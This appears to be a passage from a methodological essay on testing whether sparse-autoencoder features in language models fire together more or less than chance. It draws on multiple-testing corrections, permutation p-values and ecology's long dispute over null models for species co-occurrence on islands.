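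Even pair 3 could qualify if many more pairs like it overlapped than chance predicts. Moore's sentences contain 391 million possible pairs of an English word and a French word that each occur only once. Each pair has a 0.000002 chance of landing in the same sentence pair, so about 782 should do so by accident. Moore found 19,312. Only about 4% of those are likely to be accidents, although a single coincidence would prove little by itself. In the imagined dictionary, chance alone produces about 53,700 overlapping pairs. If a real dictionary with the same firing counts had 60,000, about nine in ten would be accidental. It would need more than a million overlapping pairs for the accidental share to fall to 5%.

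The tests for different feature pairs also depend on each other. If A and A′ are near-duplicates, testing A against B and A′ against B is almost the same as running one test twice. Bonferroni is still valid, but stricter than necessary. Geneticists have the same problem with neighbouring positions on the genome, and *Fast and efficient QTL mapper for thousands of molecular phenotypes* handles it by estimating an effective number of tests, which is lower than the actual number.

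Dependence is a more serious problem for the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Covering every form of dependence would require cutoffs about 19 times stricter for 134 million tests. Dependence also makes false discoveries occur in groups. If A overlaps B by chance, A′ probably does too, and the three can look like a small group of related features. The share of false links can therefore vary widely between analyses, even if it averages 5%.

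### The limits of shuffling

When a null model has no formula, researchers shuffle the firing table S times and count the number of shuffles, b, in which the overlap is at least as large as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain that the p-value should be

p = (b + 1) / (S + 1)

The added 1 represents the real data, which are one of the possible arrangements. With S shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 / (S + 1), however strong the association. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ would take about 2.7 billion shuffles.

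Leaving out the added 1 produces false positives that survive any correction. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has a real effect, about 30 will score higher than all their shuffles and get a p-value of exactly zero.

One way around the limit is to extrapolate. *Fewer permutations, more accurate P-values* (Knijnenburg, Wessels and colleagues, 2009) fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest shuffled values and uses it to estimate the probabilities of even larger ones. The genetics program *eQTLMAPT* used this method to obtain p-values down to 10⁻⁸ from 1,000 shuffles, whereas plain counting stopped at 10⁻³. The fitted curve sometimes ends below the observed value, which again gives a p-value of zero. *permApprox* (Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by forcing the curve to extend beyond that value.

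I doubt extrapolation would help much with rare features. Pair 3 would produce a shared token an average of 0.4 times in 1,000 shuffles, so there would usually be no tail to fit. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* also advises against using fitted tails to compute p-values for false discovery rate control, because with few shuffles the results were either too conservative or invalid.

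Pooling seems more promising. Under Fisher's null model, all pairs with the same two firing counts have the same null distribution, so researchers can pool their shuffled overlaps. In the imagined dictionary, where every feature fires 20 times, one shuffle gives 134 million values and 20 shuffles give 2.7 billion. In a real dictionary, researchers would have to group features that have similar firing counts and that match on anything else the null model preserves, such as the kind of text in which a feature fires.

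A third approach is to record only the largest score in each shuffle and compare the largest real score with those maxima. This automatically corrects for the number of tests, and 19 shuffles are enough to reach p = 0.05. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses this approach for single features. The largest real difference in average activation between two groups was 31.55, while the maxima from 200 shuffles averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55. With 200 shuffles, the paper can report only p < 0.005.

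Lift works poorly as the score here because the largest lift in a shuffled table usually comes from very rare features. In the imagined dictionary, that maximum would be at least 5,000, so Pair 2, with a lift of 500, would fail despite its tiny p-value. Scoring each pair by its exact p-value, and recording the smallest one in each shuffle, avoids this problem.

### When nearly everything is significant

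The opposite problem arises with enough text, when even very weak links can become statistically significant. *Language is never, ever, ever, random* (Kilgarriff, 2005) argues that the null hypothesis is never true of language, because people do not choose words at random. A test therefore mostly shows whether there was enough data to reject it. Kilgarriff's example is whether people who buy cat food are more or less likely to buy shoe polish on the same trip. The weather, the day of the week or the shopper's income could easily create a weak link, even though there is no obvious reason for one. A thousand or even a million shopping trips would not reveal it, but a billion probably would.

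Kilgarriff also split 820 long texts from the British National Corpus at random into two halves and compared how often each word occurred in each half. If individual words had been assigned to the halves at random, the average error term in the chi-squared formula would have been 0.5. It was 18.76 for the ten most common words and 1.15 for the rarest group. Most of the common words therefore differed "significantly" between two halves of the same collection, partly because a text that uses a word once tends to use it again.

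The same thing would happen with features. Two features that each fire on 1% of tokens and have a true lift of 1.01 would fire together on about 101 tokens in a million, where chance predicts 100. No test could detect that difference. In four billion tokens, the same 1% excess would pass the Bonferroni threshold for testing all 134 million pairs, and it would be real but too small to be of much interest.

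Pairs of common features therefore have to be judged by effect size. Griffith and colleagues measure it as the observed overlap minus the expected overlap, divided by the number of sites. This measure works better for 17 islands than for a million tokens, where it is 0.001 for pair 1 and 0.000005 for pair 2. Lift with a margin of error is more informative. Its approximate 95% interval is 1.17 to 1.23 for pair 1, about 160 to 1,170 for pair 2, and about 60 to 14,000 for pair 3. Pair 1's association is certain but weak, and the size of pair 3's is very uncertain. These intervals treat each pair as if it were the only one examined, so they are too favorable to a pair picked from the top of a long list.

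Koplenig (2019) goes further, arguing that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests because collections of naturally occurring text don't meet the assumptions needed to generalise from a sample to a language. But effect size alone works badly for rare events. In a study Kilgarriff cites of the grammatical patterns that verbs take, a simple threshold on relative frequency beat two significance tests but was poor at finding infrequent patterns. Kilgarriff accepts that Dunning's concerns about small counts apply to rare events, and directs the argument about randomness at frequent ones.

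A sensible rule is to require both statistical significance and a minimum effect size. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) applies this rule to single features, requiring a Bonferroni-corrected p-value of at most 0.01 and a difference of at least 0.3 standard deviations between two kinds of text.

### Features that avoid each other

Showing that two features fire together less often than chance predicts takes far more text than showing that they do so more often. If the expected overlap is E tokens and E is small compared with the firing counts, the probability of no overlap is about e^(−E), which falls to 5% when E is 3. The features in pair 2 each fire once in 10,000 tokens, so zero overlap becomes informative only after about 300 million tokens. (The earlier figure of 500 million used an expected overlap of 5, which corresponds to a p-value of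 0.007.) Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 134 million pairs would take about 2.2 billion tokens.

Researchers often use much less data. *MetaSAEs* (2026), a study of co-occurrence between SAE features, computed firing rates over 35 million tokens. In a sample of that size, two equally common features would each have to fire at least once in about 3,400 tokens for zero overlap to be significant at even the 5% level.

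This is unfortunate because avoidance can reveal how features are organised. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), an artificial benchmark, most of the 16,384 features belong to trees in which the branches under any one parent never fire together. For example, a feature for animals might have mutually exclusive branches for cats, dogs and horses. The layout implies at least 16,128 mutually exclusive pairs, but these are only about 0.01% of all pairs, and a search would have to separate them from the many pairs of rare features that also show no overlap.

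In the finch data, Griffith and colleagues found 14 pairs of species that shared significantly more islands than expected and only one, the pair described above, that shared significantly fewer. They tested 64 pairs at the 5% level, so chance alone could produce about three results like that one. They also labelled seven pairs "unclassifiable" because the overlap was not close to its expected value but there were too few data to decide. Studies of features could use the same category, since a non-significant result for two rare features is otherwise easy to mistake for evidence that they are unrelated.

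### Minimum counts and fresh text

The minimum counts described earlier apply to the observed overlap, but Griffith and colleagues' software by default removes pairs whose expected overlap is below one site. This is reasonable when testing for avoidance, because such pairs could never show avoidance. When testing for positive associations, it would discard pair 2 despite its tiny p-value.

No single minimum on the observed overlap suits every pair, although a low one would keep pair 2. In the earlier table, three shared tokens are enough for features that fire 20 times in a million, while features that fire 10,000 times need about 170. A fixed minimum of ten would reject good evidence for the rarer features and, for the more frequent ones, accept an overlap only a tenth as large as chance would produce.

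Dropping rare features before looking at any overlaps also reduces the number of tests to correct for, and removing half the features removes about three quarters of the pairs. Pairs dropped because they turned out not to overlap still count as tests, because looking at the overlap was already a test.

Testing on held-out data is a stricter check. *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining* (2011) describes a method Webb proposed, which searches for associations in one half of the data and tests only the promising ones in the other half. The Bonferroni correction covers only those candidates. With 100,000 of them, the threshold would be 5 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

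Splitting the data leaves each half with only half the evidence. Pair 2 passes comfortably on the full data, but if its five shared tokens split three and two, it would pass with three in the test half and fail with two. Running the model on new text avoids this loss. Of the 53,700 accidental pairs in the imagined dictionary, only about 21 would share a token again in a second million tokens. If a pair like pair 3 really did share 5% of its firings, it would have about a 63% chance of sharing a token again.

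## Ecology's dispute over what a null model should hold fixed

If a null model keeps the wrong properties of the real data, neither more data nor a stricter threshold will fix the test. Ecologists have argued since the 1970s about which properties to keep. Their tables are laid out like a firing table, with species in place of features and islands in place of tokens.

### Checkerboards

In 1975 the ecologist Jared Diamond described the land birds of the Bismarck Archipelago, near New Guinea. Some pairs of similar species never lived on the same island, even though their islands were intermixed like the black and white squares of a checkerboard. Diamond attributed this to competition, arguing that two species that need the same food can't both persist on a small island, so whichever holds the island keeps the other out. He also proposed seven "assembly rules" for bird communities. Under the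 first, only certain combinations of related species exist in nature. Under the second, those combinations resist invaders, and under the fifth, some pairs of species never coexist.

In 1979, Edward Connor and Daniel Simberloff asked how many such patterns would appear if each species had colonised the islands independently of the others. *The checkerboard score and species distributions* (Stone and Roberts, 1990) describes the three constraints they used to generate random tables. Each species kept its real number of islands, and each island kept its real number of species. A species could occur only on islands whose species count fell within the range of the islands it really occupied. The constraints were meant to preserve differences that would exist even without competition, such as large islands holding more species than small ones and some birds colonising better than others.

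One of Connor and Simberloff's tests used 56 bird species on the 28 islands of Vanuatu, then called the New Hebrides. They counted how many pairs of species shared no islands, one island, two islands and so on, and the random tables gave nearly the same counts. The p-value was between 0.90 and 0.95. They concluded that nobody could infer assembly rules from patterns like these. Eichhorn (2016), in *Your move*, points out that they claimed only that the patterns looked no different from ones a random process might have produced. Many readers nevertheless took them to mean that birds colonise islands at random.

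### Diamond and Gilpin's reply

In 1982 Diamond and Michael Gilpin published a long list of objections. They argued that Connor and Simberloff had diluted the evidence by testing all pairs of species together, including pairs that would hardly compete, such as a pigeon and a kingfisher. The Bismarck data used in *The checkered history of checkerboard distributions* (Connor, Collins and Simberloff, 2013) support this argument. The 150 species form 11,175 pairs, but only 102 are of the same genus, so even a strong effect in those 102 would hardly change the total. Connor and colleagues acknowledge that most researchers now test only species of the same genus or the same guild, a group that uses the same resources in similar ways.

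Diamond and Gilpin also doubted that the test could detect a checkerboard. They made up a table of 20 species on 20 islands in which 10 of the 190 pairs never shared an island, and reported that the test showed nothing unusual. Simberloff and Connor replied that it did show something unusual once they merged some of the categories in the chi-squared calculation.

Stone and Roberts later found a more basic fault in that calculation. The chi-squared test assumes the counts are independent, but each Vanuatu species belongs to 55 pairs, so moving one species to another island can change many pairs. Stone and Roberts kept Connor and Simberloff's constraints and replaced the test with a new score.

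### The C-score

The checkerboard score, or C-score, gives partial credit to species that mostly avoid each other. For two species A and B, in the notation used for features:

C_AB = (n_A − n_AB) × (n_B − n_AB)

The C-score for species A and B is the number of islands that have A without B multiplied by the number that have B without A. This product counts the ways to choose one island of each kind, and each choice forms a checkerboard of two species and two islands. The C-score of a whole table is the average over all pairs of species.

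Here are two tables from Stone and Roberts, each with four species on four islands. Every species lives on two islands, and every island has two species.

| Species | Table 1, islands 1 to 4 | Table 2, islands 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 | 1 0 1 0 |
| C | 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 1 |
| D | 0 0 1 1 | 0 0 1 1 |

In table 1, A and B share both their islands and score (2 − 2) × (2 − 2) = 0, as do C and D. The other four pairs share no islands and score 2 × 2 = 4 each. The C-score is 16 / 6 = 2.67. In table 2, four pairs share one island and score 1 each. The other two pairs, A with D and B with C, share none and score 4 each. The C-score is 12 / 6 = 2.

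The table is small enough to compute the complete null distribution. Exactly 90 tables have the same row and column totals, of which 18 are relabelled versions of table 1 and 72 of table 2. A score of 2.67 therefore occurs by chance 20% of the time, which is no evidence of avoidance. Stone and Roberts criticise Connor and Simberloff for giving each type of table equal weight, which would have made this probability 50%.

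The birds of Vanuatu had a C-score of 9.53. In 1,000 random tables with the same constraints, the average was 9.13 and the highest was 9.41. Stone and Roberts used the same birds and null model that had previously shown a near-perfect match with chance, and they found a clear departure from chance only because they measured the pattern differently.

It is less clear that the departure reflects avoidance. An island with T species contributes T(T − 1)/2 cases of two species sharing an island, so a null model that fixes the number of species on each island also fixes the total number of these cases. Both small tables have four. If some pairs share fewer islands, others must share more. When all species are equally common, the C-score depends only on how unevenly the sharing is spread among pairs, and table 1 scores higher partly because A and B always live together. Connor and colleagues similarly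 object that the C-score measures departure from randomness rather than exclusiveness.

### The Narcissus effect

The objection that proved hardest to answer is that competition may already have reduced the number of islands on which a species lives. A null model that takes this total from the data would then include part of the effect it is supposed to detect. Robert Colwell and David Winkler named this the Narcissus effect in 1984.

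Suppose either of two pigeon species could live on any of an archipelago's ten islands, but competition keeps them from living on the same one. Without competition, they would share all ten. If they instead take five islands each, random placement with those totals gives an average overlap of 2.5 islands and a 1 in 252 chance of no overlap, so a test against this null model would easily detect the competition.

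Now suppose one species is stronger and holds nine islands, leaving one for the other. Competition is as complete as before, and the two still never share an island. But a null model that keeps these counts and places the species at random also keeps them apart one time in ten, so the result isn't significant. If the weaker species loses its last island too, it disappears from the table and the pair can't be tested.

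Keeping the island totals fixed can hide even more. In a table of just these two pigeons, each island has one species. Every random table with the same totals also has one species per island, so it is also a perfect checkerboard, and the real table looks ordinary. Adding the archipelago's other birds reduces this problem, because the island totals then depend mostly on other species, but counting pairs among all those birds brings back the dilution that Diamond and Gilpin complained about. The best compromise seems to be to shuffle the whole table and then examine only the related pairs, as Connor and colleagues did in 2013.

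The main defence of fixed totals is Gotelli's *Null Model Analysis of Species Co-occurrence Patterns* (2000). Gotelli accepts that competition may affect the totals, but reports that null models with fixed totals still detect artificial checkerboards blurred by a good deal of random noise. Letting the species totals vary creates a worse problem, because the test then finds patterns in random data. Gotelli adds that statisticians also condition on row and column totals in ordinary contingency tables, and that anyone who suspects that competition changes the island totals can test them separately.

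This is a good defence of the method as a way to detect patterns beyond the totals, but it doesn't help with the nine-to-one pigeons, whose competition shows up almost entirely in the totals. The Narcissus effect therefore weakens negative results much more than positive ones. Stone and Roberts considered the objection serious but deliberately kept the constraints, because a pattern that stands out even against a null model biased towards hiding it is more convincing.

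### Nine null models and four scores

Gotelli compared null models by experiment to try to settle which ones work. A null model can treat the species totals in three ways. It can ignore them and make all species equally likely to occur, make each species' chance of occurring proportional to its observed total while letting the randomized totals vary, or hold the totals fixed. The same three options exist for the site totals, which gives nine combinations.

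Gotelli paired each null model with four scores. If species compete, two of them should be higher than chance: the number of species pairs that never occur together and the C-score. The other two, the number of different species combinations found at the sites and the variance ratio, should be lower. The variance ratio is the variance of the number of species per site divided by the sum of the variances of the individual species. It is small when every site has about the same number of species, as might happen if competition limits how many can coexist.

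To look for false positives, Gotelli needed tables that were random by construction. The starting point was a real table of 17 finch species on 19 West Indian islands, with 55 occurrences in all. Gotelli randomised it in four ways: by scattering the occurrences over the whole table, by shuffling each species evenly among the islands, by shuffling each species with a preference for islands that had more species, and by shuffling with a preference for larger islands. Each way produced 100 tables, and every combination of null model and score tested each table against 1,000 randomisations. A sound test should reject about 10% of them, 5% in each direction. These are the shares actually rejected, averaged over the four kinds of table:

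| Species totals | Site totals | Pairs that never meet | C-score | Variance ratio | Species combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 72% | 76% | 14% | 34% |
| Equal | Proportional | 89% | 73% | 12% | 11% |
| Equal | Fixed | 77% | 77% | 77% | 49% |
| Proportional | Equal | 77% | 73% | 12% | 11% |
| Proportional | Proportional | 91% | 56% | 8% | 6% |
| Proportional | Fixed | 74% | 76% | 62% | 16% |
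| Fixed | Equal | 7% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Fixed | Proportional | 16% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 8% | 10% | no test | 1% |

For the C-score and the count of species pairs that never occur together, every null model that let the species totals vary rejected more than half of the random tables. The three that kept the species totals fixed did far better, although the paper's abstract overstates this by calling them all "invulnerable" to false positives. With proportional site totals, the C-score still rejected 27% of random tables, and Gotelli warns against that combination later in the paper. The variance ratio has no result in the last row because it depends only on the species and site totals, so it never changes when both are fixed.

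The design favours this outcome to some extent, because three of the four kinds of random table came from shuffling each species separately, which is also how the null models with fixed species totals work. Still, real species differ greatly in how common they are, so a null model that treats them as equally common seems likely to fail on real data too. Gotelli mentions a study of desert rodents that implicitly assumed equally common species. Its patterns were no longer significant when other researchers adjusted for the species' actual frequencies and geographic ranges.

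Gotelli also tested for the opposite error, missing real structure. He started with another of Diamond and Gilpin's artificial tables, in which 100 of 190 species pairs never occurred together, and gradually scrambled it by swapping cells within each row. The count of pairs that never occur together and the number of species combinations often lost significance almost at once, because a single misplaced species can break a perfect checkerboard or create a new combination. The variance ratio was somewhat less sensitive to the scrambling. The C-score with both totals fixed performed best, remaining significant until about half the cells had moved.

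### Finches on islands and ants in traps

In the real finch data, the choice of null model can reverse the conclusion. Of the 136 pairs of finch species, 91 never share an island. If all species and all islands are treated alike, the expected number is only 71, so the finches seem to avoid each other. But several of the species are rare, and rare species often share no island just by chance. Holding fixed the number of islands each species occupies raises the expected number to 95. Also holding fixed the number of species on each island gives 89, which is still close to the observed 91.

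With the C-score, the error runs in the other direction. The finches score 3.79, and the null model that treats everything alike predicts 7.21, which would mean that they share islands unusually often. With both totals fixed, the null model predicts 2.75, and the finches appear to avoid each other (p < 0.001). Gotelli concludes that the finches share fewer islands than expected but have no particular tendency to form perfect checkerboards.

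Even that conclusion may rely too heavily on the C-score. Gotelli rearranged the finch table 10,000 times with its totals fixed and kept the version with the highest C-score. That version had 86 species pairs that never occurred together, slightly fewer than the average of about 90, so a very high C-score can evidently arise without extra checkerboards.

The second dataset came from 25 small traps for ground-foraging ants, set in a five-metre square in a Virginia field. Thirteen traps caught nothing. The ants' C-score was 2.07, compared with an expected 2.15 when the null model kept each species' total and treated all traps alike. When the null model made each trap's chances proportional to its actual catch, the expected score fell to 1.67 and the result became significant, at p = 0.007. That rule never places ants in the traps that caught nothing, so the null model puts all the species in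 the other 12. The species occur together more often there, and the real ants appear to avoid each other by comparison.

This is why Gotelli gives different advice for the two kinds of data, although in both cases the null model should keep the species totals. Islands differ in size and in how many species they can support, so a null model for full island species lists should also keep the island totals. Identical traps in a uniform field differ mostly by luck, so a null model for trap samples should treat the traps as equal. Gotelli also recommends running several null models to see which assumption changes the result, but concedes that this tempts researchers to search for an analysis that supports what they already believe.

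### Ninety-six communities

Much of the early dispute concerned a few island birds. Gotelli and McCabe (2002), in *Species Co-occurrence*, therefore applied the null model with both totals fixed to 96 published tables of plants and animals, from quarter-metre plots in old fields to large oceanic islands. For each table, they measured how many standard deviations the real score lay from the average score of 1,000 random tables. On average, the C-score was 2.63 standard deviations above chance, the number of species pairs that never occurred together was 1.25 above, and the number of species combinations was 0.63 below. All three results agree with Diamond's predictions. The departures from chance were larger for birds, mammals and plants than for most cold-blooded animals, though ants looked more like the warm-blooded groups.

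Gotelli and McCabe write that these results settle the controversy over whether species usually occur together less than chance predicts, but they leave the cause open. Species can avoid each other because they need different habitats, or because they evolved in different places and never spread. Table 1 could easily describe two forest birds and two grassland birds that have never competed. The 1.25 for pairs that never meet is probably better evidence of avoidance than the larger figure for the C-score, because the C-score can rise when species cluster. But different habitats could produce the 1.25 just as well.

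### The dispute resumes

Diamond's side returned to the original islands and examined each pair of species separately. Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2009), in *Pairwise co-existence of Bismarck and Solomon landbird species*, found that in both archipelagoes, pairs from the same genus were more likely than other pairs to share unusually few islands. When Collins, Simberloff and Connor published a contrary analysis of the Bismarcks, Sanderson, Diamond and Pimm (2011), in *Response to Collins et al. (2011)*, accused them of ignoring over 80% of the available data and using far too few random tables.

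In 2013, Connor and colleagues responded with a stricter definition of a checkerboard, which they applied to three archipelagoes. A table of zeros and ones doesn't record where the islands are, so two species that live at opposite ends of an archipelago look the same in it as two whose islands are interspersed. Only the second case fits Diamond's idea of a checkerboard. Connor and colleagues therefore counted a pair as a "true checkerboard" only if the two species never share an island, occur in at least one island group in common, and have ranges that overlap more than expected by chance. They defined a species' range as the smallest convex outline around all the islands where it lives. Their null model also kept each species within the island groups where it actually occurs.

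In the Bismarcks, 27 pairs of species from the same genus never shared an island, but the ranges of 17 of those pairs did not overlap at all. Two of the remaining ten had ranges that overlapped more than the average random table predicted, and neither passed a significance test even at the lenient 20% level. In the Solomon Islands, 23 same-genus pairs never shared an island, and none qualified. Vanuatu had no such pairs. However, 20 pairs from different genera and guilds did pass the test in the Solomons, which suggests that such patterns can arise without competition.

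The same counts offer some support to the other side. If we exclude pairs with separate ranges, about 12% of same-genus pairs in the Bismarcks never share an island, compared with 5% of other pairs. This comparison is crude, since it ignores how common each species is and rests on only ten pairs, but the difference is in the direction that Sanderson and colleagues reported.

Diamond, Pimm and Sanderson objected in 2015 that the analysis should have covered the species' entire ranges instead of one archipelago at a time. They thought the map of two cuckoo-doves, *Macropygia mackinlayi* and *M. nigrirostris*, plainly called for competition as an explanation. Connor and colleagues replied that the doves had met two of their three criteria, but the birds' ranges did not overlap significantly more than chance predicted. They doubted that a global analysis would change this, though neither side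 had done one. Diamond and his co-authors had also complained that the analysis left out vagrants, birds that reach an island without settling there. Connor and colleagues replied that a vagrant may fail to settle because of predators, unsuitable habitat or too few companions, so its failure isn't evidence of competition.

In a 2015 book, Sanderson and Pimm called the analysis of co-occurrence a solved problem. Eichhorn disagreed in a review of the book. Two freshwater ducks in Vanuatu share more islands than expected by chance. Sanderson and Pimm attribute this to a shared habitat, but they attribute avoidance between other close relatives to competition. Neither result is much of a test of these explanations, because one is available whichever result occurs. Eichhorn also worried that researchers can influence the outcome by choosing which species and islands to include.

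### Interaction and the burden of proof

Blanchet, Cazelles and Gravel took the argument further in *Co-occurrence is not evidence of ecological interactions* (2020). Drawing on probability, sampling and theories of food webs and coexistence, they argued that the presence or absence of a significant association between two species is poor evidence of whether they interact.

A null model test can reject independence between species that don't interact, and it can miss an interaction that exists. In a hypothetical example of the first case, ten of 20 islands are forested and ten are grassy. One bird lives on seven of the forested islands and another on seven of the grassy ones. If the birds were placed at random with those totals, they would share 2.45 islands on average and share none only 2.2% of the time. The test correctly rejects independence, but habitat explains the pattern without any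 interaction between the birds. If the null model keeps each bird within its habitat, the expected overlap drops to zero, which matches the observed overlap. In an example of the second case, a predator and its prey both live on all 20 islands. They share every island in every random table, so no null model that keeps their totals could detect the link. Gotelli and Ulrich list the inclusion of habitat suitability among the challenges that null models still face.

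A separate criticism concerns which hypothesis ecologists should accept by default when the evidence is weak. Diamond took a checkerboard as a sign of competition unless someone could explain it another way, while Connor and Simberloff assumed independent colonisation until the data ruled it out. In *Not null enough* (2018), the philosophers William Bausman and Marta Halina object to the second approach, arguing that ecologists sometimes call a hypothesis "null" because it is simple and then accept it until someone disproves it. The design of a randomised experiment gives researchers a reason to treat "no effect" differently from other hypotheses. Nobody assigned the birds to their islands at random, so independent colonisation is a claim about what happened there and needs evidence just as competition does.

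In the search for true checkerboards, for example, Connor and colleagues estimated that their test would have had a 54% chance of detecting a true checkerboard within a genus if the Bismarcks had exactly one, or 75% if there were three. They accept that they could have missed one or two. Their result is strong evidence against Diamond's view that competition produces checkerboards widely, but it can't establish that the Bismarcks have none.

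## Shuffles that keep feature frequency and token totals

Researchers can use ecology's null models by treating features as species and tokens as sites, but features differ from species in ways that affect which null model to choose.

### How far features resemble species

Firing tables are much larger than the tables ecologists test. The West Indian finch table has 323 cells, while a dictionary of 16,384 features run over a million tokens gives 16.4 billion. Methods that work well on small tables may not work well on large ones. In Ulrich and Gotelli's *Disentangling community patterns of nestedness and species co-occurrence*, the C-score was more than two standard deviations above chance in about 20% of simulated communities with more than 2,500 cells, compared with 6% of smaller ones. They advise caution when using the score on tables above that size.

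Ecologists have also mostly looked for species that avoid each other, whereas interpretability researchers mostly look for features that fire together. This reverses which null model is the cautious one. The help page *Co-occurrence*, for the ecology program EcoSim, explains that unrelated species share sites more often when the sites are more unequal. A null model that treats all sites as equal therefore sets the expected overlap too low, which makes avoidance harder to find but makes unrelated features look related.

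The third difference is that features are easier to experiment on. Ecologists can seldom remove a bird species from an archipelago to see what happens, but a researcher can turn a feature up or down and run the model again. When such an experiment can follow, a null model only has to pick out pairs worth testing. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* uses co-firing as one way to predict what changing a feature will disturb. It takes the rates at which all other features fire alongside a given feature, scales them to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, which is high when the co-firing is spread over many partners.

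### Three null models on one table

The loosest null model keeps only the total number of firings and treats all cells in the feature-by-token table as equally likely. A stricter one keeps each feature's firing count and places its firings on random tokens, as Fisher's exact test does. The strictest of the three also keeps the number of features that fire on each token, so each random table has the same row and column sums as the real one.

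The ten-token text about the bank and the river is small enough to work out all three exactly. There are 740 tables with its row and column totals.

| Pair | Observed overlap | Expected, all cells alike | Expected, firing counts kept | Expected, firing counts and token totals kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "money" and "inside a sentence" | 3 | 1.25 | 2.4 | 3 |
| "money" and the word "bank" | 1 | 1.25 | 0.6 | 0.63 |

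When the shuffle treats all cells alike, every pair of features has the same expected overlap, so "money" and "bank" seem to fire together slightly less often than expected by chance. Keeping each feature's firing count corrects that. Keeping the token totals as well removes the remaining excess overlap between "money" and "inside a sentence". Only eight tokens have any firings, and "inside a sentence" fires eight times, so all 740 tables put it on the same eight tokens. Every firing of "money" therefore overlaps with it in every table.

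Ecologists largely gave up on the loosest null model after Gotelli's tests, and it seems no better for features, whose firing rates differ by factors of thousands. Some work on SAEs already controls for firing rate. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, uses a null model matched on firing rate when looking for features that are new compared with a reference dictionary. The apparently new features had median firing rates of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for the shared ones, and the paper concludes that firing rate could explain a substantial part of the apparent novelty. Published shuffles of SAE features that also keep the token totals seem to be rare or nonexistent.

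### Busy tokens raise every pair's overlap

When some tokens have many active features and others have few, two unrelated features will both tend to fire on the tokens with many. They will therefore overlap more than their firing counts alone would predict.

To calculate how much more, let T_t be the total for token t and F the number of firings in the whole table. One of EcoSim's null models scatters the firings so that a cell's chance of receiving any one of them is proportional to its row total times its column total. With F firings to scatter, the cell for feature i and token t receives on average

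p(i, t) = n_i × T_t / F

Adding this up over all tokens gives the feature's firing count n_i, and adding it up over all features gives the token total T_t. As long as p(i, t) is below 1, it can serve as the probability that the feature fires on that token. If A and B fire independently with these probabilities, their expected overlap is

Σ (n_A × T_t / F) × (n_B × T_t / F) = n_A × n_B × Σ T_t² / F²

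F equals N times the average token total, so this becomes

expected overlap = (n_A × n_B / N) × (average of T²) / (average of T)²

The first factor is the usual expected count. The second is the same for every pair of features and depends only on how much the token totals vary.

If half the tokens have 20 active features and half have 100, the average total is 60, and its square is 3,600. The average of the squared totals is (400 + 10,000) / 2 = 5,200. Two unrelated features therefore have an expected lift of 5,200 / 3,600 = 1.44.

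A direct count gives the same answer. If A and B each fire 10,000 times in a million tokens, each fires about 1,667 times in the quiet half and 8,333 times in the busy half. The expected overlap is 1,667² / 500,000 = 5.6 tokens in the quiet half and 8,333² / 500,000 = 138.9 in the busy half. The total is about 144 tokens, compared with 100 from the simple formula.

Keeping token totals fixed can reverse a result that looked certain. The features in Pair 1 share 6,000 tokens, compared with 5,000 expected from their firing counts alone, and sampling error could not explain the resulting lift of 1.2. With token totals also fixed, the expected overlap rises to 7,222 and the lift falls to 0.83, so the features overlap less than expected by chance. Pair 2's lift falls from 500 to about 346, which is still far above 1. Token totals therefore matter most for common features with modest lifts.

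The second factor also equals 1 + (s/m)², where s is the standard deviation of the token totals and m is their average. Here s is 40 and m is 60, so the factor is 1.44. A researcher can compute the factor from a histogram of token totals before shuffling. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average, the factor is 1.01 and few conclusions will depend on it.

Token totals vary with content. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that fewer features fire on short token sequences that are common in text than on rarer ones. The same model run on the same text gives the same token totals every time, so this variation isn't due to chance. Tokens are therefore closer to islands than to traps in Gotelli's reasoning, and the null model should normally keep their totals.

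### Exactly k features per token

Some dictionaries have exactly k active features on every token, so this number does not vary. The SAEs in *Llama Scope* use k = 50, for example. The factor is then exactly 1, but a smaller effect remains because each active feature leaves one fewer place for the others.

Take m equally frequent features, and suppose A fires on a certain token. The other m − 1 features share the remaining k − 1 places, so B fires there with probability (k − 1) / (m − 1). B's overall firing rate is k / m. Dividing the first by the second gives

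expected lift = (1 − 1/k) × m / (m − 1) ≈ 1 − 1/k

For k = 64 this is 0.984, and for k = 50 it is 0.98. An expected overlap of 100 tokens becomes about 98, a difference that could be detected only in very common pairs. When features are not equally frequent, the shortfall varies from pair to pair.

The same competition exists when token totals vary. A token with T active features contains T(T − 1) ordered pairs of distinct features, not T². In the example with token totals of 20 and 100, the exact factor for equally frequent features is therefore 5,140 / 3,600 = 1.43. The value of 1.44 comes from treating all cells as independent.

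In a dictionary with exactly k features per token, Fisher's exact test is nearly right and a more elaborate shuffle adds little. But the k a paper reports may be only an average. The SAEs in *MetaSAEs* use BatchTopK, which picks the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the average is fixed at 64 per token but individual tokens can have more or fewer. A feature's firing also depends on which other tokens are in the batch. Before counting co-firing, the researchers therefore gave each feature a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens to preserve its firing rate. Neither rule holds each token to 64. Even with exactly k features per token, totals vary if a researcher drops some features, such as the rarest, before the analysis.

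### The 2×2 swap

The usual way to generate a table with given row and column totals is to start with the real table and scramble it by small changes that preserve all the totals. Filling in cells one at a time doesn't work, because the program tends to reach a point where the remaining firings don't fit.

*Comparing the Switch and Curveball Markov Chains for Sampling Binary Matrices* (Carstens and Kleer, 2017) describes the simplest change, the swap. The program picks two rows and two columns at random and checks the four cells where they cross. If feature A fires only on the first of the two tokens and feature B only on the second, the program moves A's firing to the second token and B's to the first. This preserves each feature's count and each token's total. If the four cells don't form such a checkerboard, the table stays as it is.

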